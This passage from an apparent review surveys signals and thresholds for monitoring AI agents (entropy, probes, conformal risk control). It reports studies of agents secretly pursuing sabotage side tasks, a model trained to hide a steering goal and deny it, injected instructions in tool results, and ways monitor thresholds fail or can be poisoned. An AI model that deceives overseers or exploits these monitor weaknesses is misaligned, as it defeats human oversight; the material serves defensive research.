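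But the same probe was no better than guessing (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting which inserted errors would make the model fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. It gave high scores to runs with an inserted error whether or not the model recovered. It was trained to detect inserted errors, not failures, so a probe trained on failures might do better. Even without an inserted error, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, which left few cases where the error could have caused the failure.

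Acting on the probe's warnings had mixed results. One method discarded the suspect earlier answer and had the model write it again. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of the runs instead of 96% to 100%, but the method introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed, so a lower probe score after an intervention doesn't show that the agent has recovered. Another method generated several candidates for the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score. With Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and introduced no errors, but four is too few to establish that the method is safe.

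In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make without any tampering. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the four models they compared, probes trained on correctness had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94, while semantic entropy had 0.55 to 0.60 and token entropy had 0.51 to 0.52.

This advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. The researchers showed Qwen2-7B an answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "True". That probability had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard question sets, about as good as classifying the activations (0.91 to 0.97).

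A probe may add less in practice than the results on misconceptions suggest. Cho and colleagues supplied a right and a wrong answer to each question and read the activations on each, whereas semantic entropy is normally computed from answers sampled from the model. If both supplied answers get the same semantic entropy because they share a question, that score can't be used to distinguish them. The study didn't test the probes on answers that the models wrote freely.

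### New tasks and new models

Within one kind of task, a probe may need few labels. Cho and colleagues averaged the activations for right and wrong answers separately, then classified each new answer by which average its activations were closer to. This was about as accurate as a trained probe. With GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the AUROC with the full dataset.

Probes can fail on tasks they weren't trained on. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they would have sent right answers to review ahead of wrong ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations contained the information, but the weights learned on TruthfulQA did not extract it.

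For instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters, training probes on several question sets at once raised the AUROC on the three other sets to between 0.73 and 0.91. But all these sets contained questions, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can judge a model's actions in long runs where it uses tools.

A probe also depends on the model whose activations it was trained on. When Cho and colleagues applied probes from GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B and vice versa, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.48. An overseer who replaces the acting model would have to collect new activations and retrain the probe. For a closed model, only the provider can do this unless it gives others access to the activations.

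### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe that predicts success from the question alone can't be detecting a mistake in the answer, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. It may only be recognising that the question is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can inflate the results for agents.

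They give an example with two software tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. Pairing each failed run with each successful one gives 100 pairs. In 82 of them the runs come from different tasks, and the failed run has the higher score in 81 of those. The other 18 pairs come from the same task, so their scores are tied and each counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the scores don't distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task.

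In general:

overall AUROC = s × AUROC within tasks + (1 − s) × AUROC across tasks

Here s is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. It is 0.18 in the example but below 0.0007 in the large collections of runs the researchers studied, so the overall AUROC in those collections barely reflects how well a predictor tells apart two attempts at the same task. A predictor based only on how often each agent had failed each task had an overall AUROC of 0.945 but exactly 0.5 within tasks.

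Linear probes also did little better than chance at distinguishing between attempts at the same task. They were trained on activations after one, three, five and ten turns, using ten attempts by each of two open models at 500 software tasks. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. For one of the models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55. The software project could be identified almost perfectly from the activations, so the probes were able to read information about the task.

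Prediction improved as a run went on. In one collection of runs by Llama 3 models, a predictor using the agent's visible behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten. Prediction also worked better on weaker agents. Among 17 models, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

An estimate of difficulty can still help an overseer decide which tasks should get a reviewer, but not when to interrupt a run. In replayed runs with a fixed amount of computation, stopping unpromising attempts increased the number of solved tasks only if the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. This threshold applies to saving computation, and a weaker signal might be worth acting on if a missed failure could destroy a company's records.

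### Detecting sabotage

Predicting that a run will fail is different from recognising that the agent is doing something it shouldn't. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for such a belief: the text contains clear evidence against the statement, the model says the opposite once an incentive to lie is removed, or its training required it to learn the opposite. Their 163,016 training examples either rely on the first kind of evidence or concern well-known facts, because these are easier to label.

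The tests of the probes used SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of tasks in which some agents were instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each tool call, the software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It then compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No", which is false once an agent has begun its side task.

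The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976 and needed far more computation. The gap was wider at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe's detection rate for steps taken once the agent had started the side task was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model. The best probes combined activations from many layers and tokens. With Kimi K3 as the agent, they scored 0.98, while a set of simple linear probes scored 0.89.

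The falsehood score can differ from token entropy because it doesn't measure uncertainty. If the server agent has instructions to destroy the records and gives "delete" a probability of 0.99, the entropy at that token is very low, but the falsehood score should be high when the agent denies having a side task. An honest agent that can't tell which of two folders to use may have high token entropy and a low falsehood score. An agent that deletes the records because it mistakes them for temporary files may score low on both. Whether deception also leaves signs of internal conflict is a separate question.

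The sabotage was also artificial, because the agents were following instructions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. At a false alarm rate of about 2%, a probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the denials to users of the free service, with whom the model behaved normally. The researchers suggest the model may take on a different persona with free users, one that doesn't believe it has the hidden goal. A probe used before deployment could therefore miss a goal that becomes active only in certain situations.

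False alarms are a problem in long runs as well. At a rate of 1% per step, 1,000 harmless steps will cause ten false alarms on average. The researchers also set their thresholds using the same runs on which they measured detection, so the rates in a new setting could be worse.

### Comparing the three signals

In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of signal on the same answers. Their agent, using Qwen3-8B, took up to six steps to answer questions that combine several facts. Token entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.753 for semantic entropy over ten sampled runs and 0.690 for a semantic entropy probe. A classifier trained on the agent's errors reached 0.808 and also scored highest in the two other set-ups. It used statistics about the generated text as well as activations, so the activations may not account for its whole lead.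 It was also trained on 512 questions from the same set as the test questions, an advantage it would lose on unfamiliar work.

| Signal | What it measures | Cost | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How widely the model's probabilities spread over the next token | Almost nothing beyond the run itself | Token probabilities | Confident errors, and actions that follow from an earlier choice |
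| Semantic entropy | How widely sampled answers spread over different meanings | One more answer or run per sample, often five to ten, plus comparing them | Text only, but the overseer must be able to draw new samples | Wrong answers that the model repeats every time |
| Probe | Whatever its training labels marked, such as errors or knowing falsehoods | Almost nothing to run, but labels and training beforehand | The model's activations | Tasks and models that differ from the training data |

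## Setting the threshold: review costs, base rates and calibration

Whichever signal an overseer uses, the costs of errors and reviews determine how likely an error must be before a review is worthwhile.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a review costs c and always catches an error, and an uncaught error costs L. If an action has a probability p of being wrong, going ahead without a review costs p × L on average. The review costs c whatever it finds, so it is worth doing when

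p × L > c, or p > c / L

With c = 5 and L = 200, the threshold is 2.5%. The unit can be money or minutes of work, because only the ratio of c to L matters. The table applies the rule to invented costs, with c = 5 throughout.

| Action | Cost of an error | Review if the error probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a word in a progress note | 1 | Never |
| Deleting a folder that has a backup | 20 | 25% |
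| Deleting the only copy of some records | 200 | 2.5% |
| Sending a large payment | 2,000 | 0.25% |

A fixed entropy threshold does not depend on L. When the server agent chose between "free", "save" and "recover", the entropy was 1.56 bits, but the loss would be less than the cost of a review even if the choice were certain to be wrong. Now suppose the agent is naming the folder to delete and assigns a probability of 0.97 to one folder and 0.03 to another. The entropy is only 0.19 bits. If the model is well calibrated, the likelier folder has a 3% chance of being wrong, and the expected loss of 6 justifies a review. A trigger set at 1 bit would call for a review only in the first case, where it isn't worth the cost.

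The overseer has to convert entropy into an error probability, for example by sorting past actions into bands by entropy and counting the errors in each band. Small probabilities take a lot of data to estimate, however. Five errors among 200 actions give an estimate of 2.5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

If a reviewer catches only a share r of errors, the rule becomes p > c / (r × L), which raises the threshold. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold goes from 2.5% to 18%.

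The rule changes again if a stronger model takes over the task instead of checking the action. Shaikh derives this case in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026). If the stronger model is right with probability q, handing over costs c + (1 − q) × L on average, so it pays when

p > (1 − q) + c / L

With q = 0.9, the threshold is 12.5%, because the stronger model brings its own 10% risk of error.

### Why most alarms can be false

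Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A trigger flags 40% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest. That makes 40 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 7.5% of the 535 flags are right. The trigger also misses 60 harmful actions.

It is still far better than chance, since reviewing 535 random actions would catch about five harmful ones. With c = 5 and L = 200, and reviewers who never miss an error, the 535 reviews cost 2,675 and prevent losses of 8,000. Reviewing 535 random actions would cost the same but prevent losses of only about 1,070. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would cost 50,000 and prevent losses of 20,000.

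The result depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same trigger would raise about 504 flags, four of them correct. Reviewing them would cost about 2,500 and prevent losses of 800. The trigger breaks even when about 0.32% of actions are harmful and 2.5% of its flags are therefore correct. An overseer needs to know the base rate to within a factor of a few to tell whether such a trigger is worth running.

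### Thresholds in model cascades

The idea of using token probabilities to decide when to hand work over comes from model cascades, in which a small model handles easy requests and passes hard ones to a larger model to save computation. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a rule dating from 1970, under which a classifier defers when its predicted label has a low probability.

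This rule is hard to extend to text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred give 0.006, although the model was equally sure of every token. Averaging over-corrects, so the rule defers too many short answers. Using a quantile of the token probabilities, such as the minimum, did better on some tasks, but no single quantile worked well on all 17 datasets.

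Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small network on several quantiles of the token scores at once to decide when to defer to a larger model. On trivia questions, deferring by the probability of the whole answer was 13% worse than deferring at random, measured by answer quality across all deferral rates, while the trained network was 15% better than random. For these questions, the network was trained to predict whether deferring would help, using cases where the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong as positive examples. The FLAN-T5 models in these tests are long out of date, but the problem of answer length applies to any trigger that adds up or averages token scores.

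### Fitting a threshold on held-out runs

Developers usually choose a threshold using held-out runs, which they have labelled as safe or harmful and have not used to train the signal. The simplest method is to pick the threshold that flags, say, 5% of the safe runs. It matters whether that 5% refers to steps or to runs. If a trigger has a false-alarm rate of p at each of n independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is

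1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. Steps in the same run are often similar, so the real figure may be lower, but for ten steps it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The remedy is to set the threshold using the highest score from each safe run.

Chance is another problem. A threshold that flags exactly 5% of a small sample may flag more than 5% of new runs. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, corrects for this by leaving a margin. With n safe held-out runs and a false-alarm limit of ε, the threshold may flag k of them as long as

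(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 4. If the next safe run is like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked by each run's highest score. With k = 4, the trigger fires only if the new run lands in the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. With fewer than 19 safe runs, no threshold meets a 5% limit, because even k = 0 gives a false alarm probability above 5%.

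This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold with too many false alarms. A stricter version limits the chance of this but needs more data. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent safe runs. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the m runs scored in the top 5% of possible scores for safe runs, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability drops below 5% at m = 59. One of Gao's tests, on agents that operate business software through a browser, had only 23 independent safe cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm.

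Neither version guarantees that the trigger will catch anything. Gao also tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. One probe predicted whether an attempt would end with the agent carrying out the hidden instructions, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far more false alarms than an overseer could handle.

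The same method can limit missed detections instead, but then the developer needs at least 19 labelled harmful runs for a 5% limit, and serious harm may be too rare to provide that many. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studies a language model that grades answers and abstains when its uncertainty is above a threshold. The researchers use human labels to set the threshold so that it limits the error rate among the cases the model does not pass on. In the example of 10,000 actions, this rate is 60 in 9,465 unreviewed actions, or 0.6%. It is an average, so some of those actions may still be much riskier than the cost rule allows.

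### CRC Monitor

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used conformal risk control to stop a model while it is still writing. In their main test, a separate verifier model scored each step of a mathematical solution, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score below the threshold. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit on average. The monitor also raised alarms earlier than a more elaborate method that analyses the whole history of scores.

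*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about a system it calls CRC Monitor, gives detection rates with false alarms limited to 20% of correct solutions. The monitor caught about 80% of wrong solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct and about 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral gets 74% of the problems wrong and Haiku 10%, so the two models need very different amounts of checking despite the similar detection rates. If false alarms are at their limit, 92% of the alarms are right for Mistral and only 29% for Haiku. As a model improves, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the monitor stays equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

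In another test, on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the monitor caught only 32% of the harmful ones at the same limit. The guarantee on false alarms still held, but the verifier's scores were less informative.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a token-level signal, the lowest log-probability of any token in the step. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this signal caught around half of Mistral's wrong solutions, while the verifier caught over 90%. Measures that use the full spread of token probabilities did no better. Fitting the threshold carefully can't make up for a weak signal. Mistral-7B is an old model, however, and the gap could differ for current ones.

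### When the model or its tasks change

Conformal risk control assumes that the held-out runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The stricter version also requires the runs to be independent. New kinds of task break exchangeability, because the new run is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the limit on the average false-alarm rate rises by the total variation distance between each held-out run and the new one, summed over the held-out runs. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With 99 held-out runs and a distance of 0.01 for each, a 5% limit becomes 104%, which is useless because a rate can't exceed 100%. A developer who knows exactly how the tasks have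 changed can restore the guarantee by reweighting the held-out runs, but few developers will know that.

In a test on AgentDojo, Gao set thresholds on one group of user tasks and applied them to another. The thresholds were meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10%, but it was 18.7% with one monitor and 20.0% with another. For the first monitor, an excess this large would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the two groups of tasks were alike.

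Updating the model can do more damage. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version but kept the same probes and thresholds. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

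AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in these tests, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen no problem. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts can cross the fixed threshold. The experiments used probes on prompts, but the same reasoning applies to token entropy, which further training can also raise or lower across all tokens.

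Updates sometimes worsen the ranking as well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two open models. After updates that involved fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, only 1% to 3% did. Duan repaired the AUROC without new labels by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old model's. Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair doesn't reliably fix the threshold. With one version of the mapping, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

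Recalculating the threshold worked better. Shire and Kim ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores, which brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine tests in the first half of their study. The stored prompts need to be protected from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who replaces ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones can raise it so far that the probe misses over 98% of harmful prompts.

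Resetting a false-alarm rate takes only harmless prompts, but estimating how often the agent is wrong requires fresh labels, which are slow to collect on a small review budget. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) measured the delay on mathematics problems, with a lenient error limit of 40%. The system took about 70 rounds to certify its first threshold when it checked every answer, and about 705 when it checked a random tenth of them. Some of the checks have to be on randomly chosen actions, because reviewers who see only flagged actions can't learn the error rate below the threshold. Random checks are also useful against a model that tries to avoid the trigger.

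### Updating the estimate during a run

A trigger that looks at one step at a time discards everything it saw earlier. Shaikh proposes keeping a running estimate of the chance that the model will succeed and updating it with each new signal:

new odds of success = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successful runs / its frequency in failing runs)

Suppose the server agent succeeds at 60% of similar tasks, so its odds of success are 1.5. It then produces a burst of high entropy of a kind three times as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The odds fall to 0.5, or a 33% chance of success. A second such burst lowers the chance to 14%. The formula assumes that the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. Real token signals are correlated even then, so the formula can count the same evidence twice.

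The best time to hand over depends on the consequences of waiting. If the model can safely continue for a few more tokens, they may show whether it is really failing, so handing over is worthwhile only once the estimated probability of success is very low. In Shaikh's main simulation, the best threshold was a success probability of 0.02 to 0.08 for most of the run, and it rose to 0.75 at the last step. An agent about to run an irreversible command is in the same position as at the last step, so the higher threshold should apply there even in the middle of a run.

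The simulation used 40,000 invented queries with artificial signals, so it tests the mathematics and not language models. With about the same amount of computation, the running estimate reached 96.0% accuracy and a fixed threshold on single signals reached 91.0%. Much of that gap depended on how much computation was allowed, since the fixed threshold reached 95.6% with slightly more.

Shaikh simulated confident errors by giving 30% of the failing queries signals that looked like success. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often because these failures looked safe. Shaikh also proves that when the threshold comes from the cost rule, errors in the estimate add at most L times their average size to the cost of a decision. With L = 200, an average error of three percentage points could add up to 6, which is more than the cost of a review.

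The test on real models was much smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B attempted 257 short Python problems and could hand them over to the 7B version. The estimate of success came from running averages of token entropy, token probability and the gap between the two leading tokens. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so handing over early meant acting on weaker evidence. Single-step entropy was less steady. It was higher in failing answers at first, but the difference disappeared and briefly reversed between about a quarter and halfway through.

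The small model alone solved 62.3% of the problems. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system handed 37% of them to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding used over 40% more tokens for about the same accuracy. Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, which understates the computation added by handing over, since the larger model needs several times as much per token. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 problems that the small one got wrong, so handing those over would not have helped. The test used a constant threshold, so the benefit of changing it during a run remains untested on real models.

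### The thresholds that models apply themselves

Some developers let the model decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* measured the threshold at which eight models escalate. Each model had to predict a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose between acting on its prediction and escalating. The prompt included a simple rule and its accuracy, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

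Qwen3.5-9B escalated when its chance of being right fell below 56%, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did so below 81%. In the GPT-5 family the order was reversed, as the threshold was 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for the larger GPT-5-mini. A model with a low threshold acts even when it is likely to be wrong. By the cost rule, a 91% threshold is right if an error is about 11 times as costly as an escalation, and a 53% threshold is right if it is about twice as costly. The prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a far less cautious agent without changing any instruction.

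The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice by that standard.

| Prompt and setting | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
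| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly whether to escalate in at least 98% of cases, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

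Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the correct choice depends on whether the accuracy is above or below 75%, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned the cost rule from training but not how to judge its own reliability, so the probability would still have to come from a calibrated signal outside the model.

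## What to do when the trigger fires: resample, re-check or ask a person

When a signal crosses its threshold, the software can have the same model write the step again, give the model something to reconsider, or call a person. Each works only under certain conditions, and even a well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the intervention can't fix the errors the trigger finds.

### When a fresh sample helps

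Suppose the server agent is about to write a command, and the bad option, deleting the folder, has probability q. If the software discards the command and resamples it, the new command also deletes the folder with probability q. So if the first command was a deletion, resampling avoids the deletion 95% of the time when q is 0.05, half the time when q is 0.5, and only 5% of the time when q is 0.95.

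An entropy trigger, however, doesn't depend on which command the model picked, because token entropy is the same for all of them, so it discards good commands as readily as bad ones. The chance of a deletion is still q after the redraw, so resampling every flagged step and keeping the new version doesn't change the error rate.

To gain anything, the overseer has to keep both versions and have someone or something choose between them, such as a person, a second model or an automated test. If this judge always recognises the better command, the result is bad only when both versions are bad, which has probability q². If the judge picks the better command from a mixed pair with probability a, the chance of a bad result falls by

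(2a − 1) × q × (1 − q)

| Chance of the bad option (q) | After one redraw, no judge | Better of two, perfect judge | Better of two, judge right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0215 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.9215 |

Resampling gains nothing if the judge is guessing (a = 0.5). The gain is largest at q = 0.5, where the entropy of a choice between two options also peaks, so entropy is a sensible trigger for this kind of resampling. At q = 0.05 there are few errors to remove, and at q = 0.95 the model picks the bad option so often that it would take 14 samples to have a better than even chance of seeing anything else.

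A majority vote can replace the judge only if the model is usually right. With three samples, a vote lowers a 5% chance of deletion to 0.7%, but raises a 95% chance to 99.3%. Discarding only low-probability commands has the same drawback, because it removes mistakes when they are rare but removes good choices when the model strongly prefers deletion.

q has to describe the particular step, because an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a folder in half of all clean-up jobs. If each sample has a 50% chance of deleting the folder in every job, drawing two samples and having a perfect judge choose between them cuts the error rate to 25%. If the agent always deletes the folder in half of the jobs and never in the others, the rate stays at 50% however many samples the overseer draws.

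The point from which the software resamples also matters. In the earlier example where the agent called some files "temporary", resampling only the command gives another deletion 99% of the time. Resampling from just before that description lowers this to about 60%. Either way, the software has to hold the command until the judge has chosen, because resampling can't undo a deletion.

### Giving the model something to reconsider

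Giving the model extra text can change its token probabilities, which resampling alone can't do. In *Entropy-Guided Loop*, Correa and de Matos (2025) tell a small OpenAI model, 4.1-mini, where its draft was uncertain. The software asks for a revision if any token has an entropy above 1.5 nats (2.2 bits), at least three tokens have probabilities below 0.5, or the draft's perplexity is above 1.4. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to the model on average, and 1.4 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.71.

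The model then receives a report with the uncertain tokens, their probabilities, the leading alternatives and a few words of context, and revises its answer once. In one example, the model was asked whether artificial general intelligence is likely by 2030. In its draft, it gave "likely" a probability of 28% and "unlikely" 25%. The revised answer acknowledged the uncertainty.

Human raters scored the answers to a curated set of technical and open-ended questions, with the score of a more expensive reasoning model set to 100%. The single drafts scored 78.3%. With the loop, the model revised 31.2% of its answers and scored 94.7%, at about a third of the reasoning model's cost.

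Correa and de Matos didn't compare this with revising every answer or a random third of them, so the result doesn't show that the trigger found the right answers to revise. Their other tests suggest that the number of revisions explains much of the gain. With a trigger based on perplexity alone, the model revised 18.4% of the answers and scored 87.3%. If the gain came entirely from the revised answers, they improved by an average of about 49 points, compared with 53 for the full trigger, and both are very large gains for one revision.

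There is better evidence that the content of the report matters. When the report left out the alternatives, the model revised the same share of answers but scored only 89.8%. The figures need caution, though, because one table gives the loop's response time as 6 to 110 seconds, while another gives an average of about 4 seconds with a revision.

*Test-time Prompt Intervention* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steps in while the model is still reasoning, mainly to make the reasoning shorter. The method splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines and measures the entropy of each step's first token. If the entropy is high, it resamples the step with different openings. One version opens with a phrase that moves the argument on, such as "Next", another may summarise, and the model's own continuation is also a candidate. The method keeps the version with the best score,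 which combines the model's confidence in that version with how much the model's predictions change between early and late layers. The researchers treat this change as a sign of deeper reasoning.

With Qwen3-8B, the method raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics and science questions from 74.5% to 75.8% and halved the length of the reasoning. Waiting for high entropy added only 0.4 points over writing several versions at every step, which gave 75.4% and slightly shorter reasoning. Removing the layer-based part of the score lowered accuracy more, to 74.4%.

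The content of the software's suggestion mattered most. Adding one that went straight to a conclusion cut the reasoning to a third of its original length, but average accuracy fell to 71.0%. On olympiad problems, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.3%. An intervention that saves work on easy tasks can therefore reduce accuracy on hard ones, and the entropy of one token doesn't show whether a task is easy or hard. The study didn't compare its results with those from randomly timed interventions.

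### Is it the timing or the advice?

*ExpSeek* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest comparison of triggers. It gives advice to agents that research questions on the web. The researchers first collected successful and failed runs on 170 training questions. A large model identified the wrong steps, described the mistake in each and wrote a hint for avoiding it. When the trigger fires in a new run, an advice model reads the run so far, selects relevant hints and adapts them to the situation.

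The trigger uses the average token entropy of each step. This average separated right from wrong intermediate steps with an AUROC of only 0.62, compared with 0.72 for final answers. The researchers suggest intermediate steps are harder to classify because an agent that is properly exploring several paths also has high entropy.

Because the signal is noisy, they set two thresholds instead of one. They refitted the boundary between right and wrong steps on 1,000 random resamples of their data and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Below this range the agent gets no advice, above it the agent always gets it, and within it the chance of advice rises steadily from 0 to 1. For intermediate steps, the range was 0.31 to 0.41 with Qwen3-8B and 0.88 to 1.38 with Qwen3-32B, so each model needed its own thresholds. The software never advises on two steps in a row, which gives the agent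 time to act on the advice.

Across four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 41.5% with the smaller agent and from 37.8% to 45.3% with the larger one. Advising only on final answers helped more than advising only on intermediate steps, as the AUROC values suggest. The table compares different triggers, with the same advice model and Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| When the agent gets advice | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: time per question | xbench: accuracy | xbench: time per question |
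|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 29.1% | 67 s | 25.6% | 51 s |
| Every other step | 38.8% | 330 s | 36.4% | 300 s |
| When Claude Sonnet 4 judges it necessary | 39.5% | 371 s | 36.6% | 315 s |
| When step entropy is high | 36.9% | 128 s | 37.2% | 144 s |

The entropy trigger was slightly less accurate than fixed timing on one benchmark and slightly more accurate on the other, but it took less than half the time on both. That saving matters on a limited budget, but it may have come simply from giving less advice, since the trigger did not fire at 68% of the checks on GAIA and 42% on xbench. The study did not include a random trigger that fired equally often, so it does not show whether entropy picks the right steps.

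Two findings give reason to doubt that entropy would beat such a trigger by much. In another test on GAIA, accuracy reached 43.0% with about two interventions per question and barely improved with more than six, so a little advice seems to provide most of the benefit. Li and colleagues also found that ranking steps by uncertainty was almost no help in predicting where an intervention would gain most.

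An overseer may not need a stronger model than the agent to write useful advice, at least for web research. The advice in the main tests came from Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than either agent, but advice from a 4-billion-parameter model also raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's accuracy, by 5.2 points on GAIA and 9.7 on xbench.

### Agents that change course without doing better

An agent stuck in a loop often has low entropy, so an entropy trigger can miss it. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) uses triggers based on behaviour instead. Its system, ToolPulse, steps in when a coding agent makes the same tool call three times in a row, edits a file it hasn't read, or runs into the same error again without changing anything. It also looks for longer stretches of similar steps. The agent then gets a message in plain language and decides what to do.

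The researchers tested four kinds of message on 90 software bugs with three models, for a total of 1,350 runs including those without help. Agents made a meaningful change after 91% of justified warnings about a repeated error and 62% of those about a long stretch of similar steps. The study didn't measure how often agents would have changed course without a warning, so the messages may not have caused all of these changes.

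The messages hardly increased the number of bugs fixed. Agents fixed 101 of 270 bugs (90 for each model) without a message, and 105, 104, 99 and 103 with the four kinds of message. The total of 105 includes 15 bugs that agents fixed only with a reminder, but they fixed another 11 only without one. Each combination ran just once, so many of these differences could be chance. A meaningful response to a warning is therefore poor evidence that the warning improved the result, because an agent that breaks out of a loop still has to find the bug.

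Short reminders that only described the problem worked best overall. They got a meaningful response to 68% of justified warnings, compared with 56% for advice that a second model wrote for the specific situation. Fixed advice worked better than a short reminder when the remedy was obvious, such as reading a file before editing it, but that comparison includes only 30 cases.

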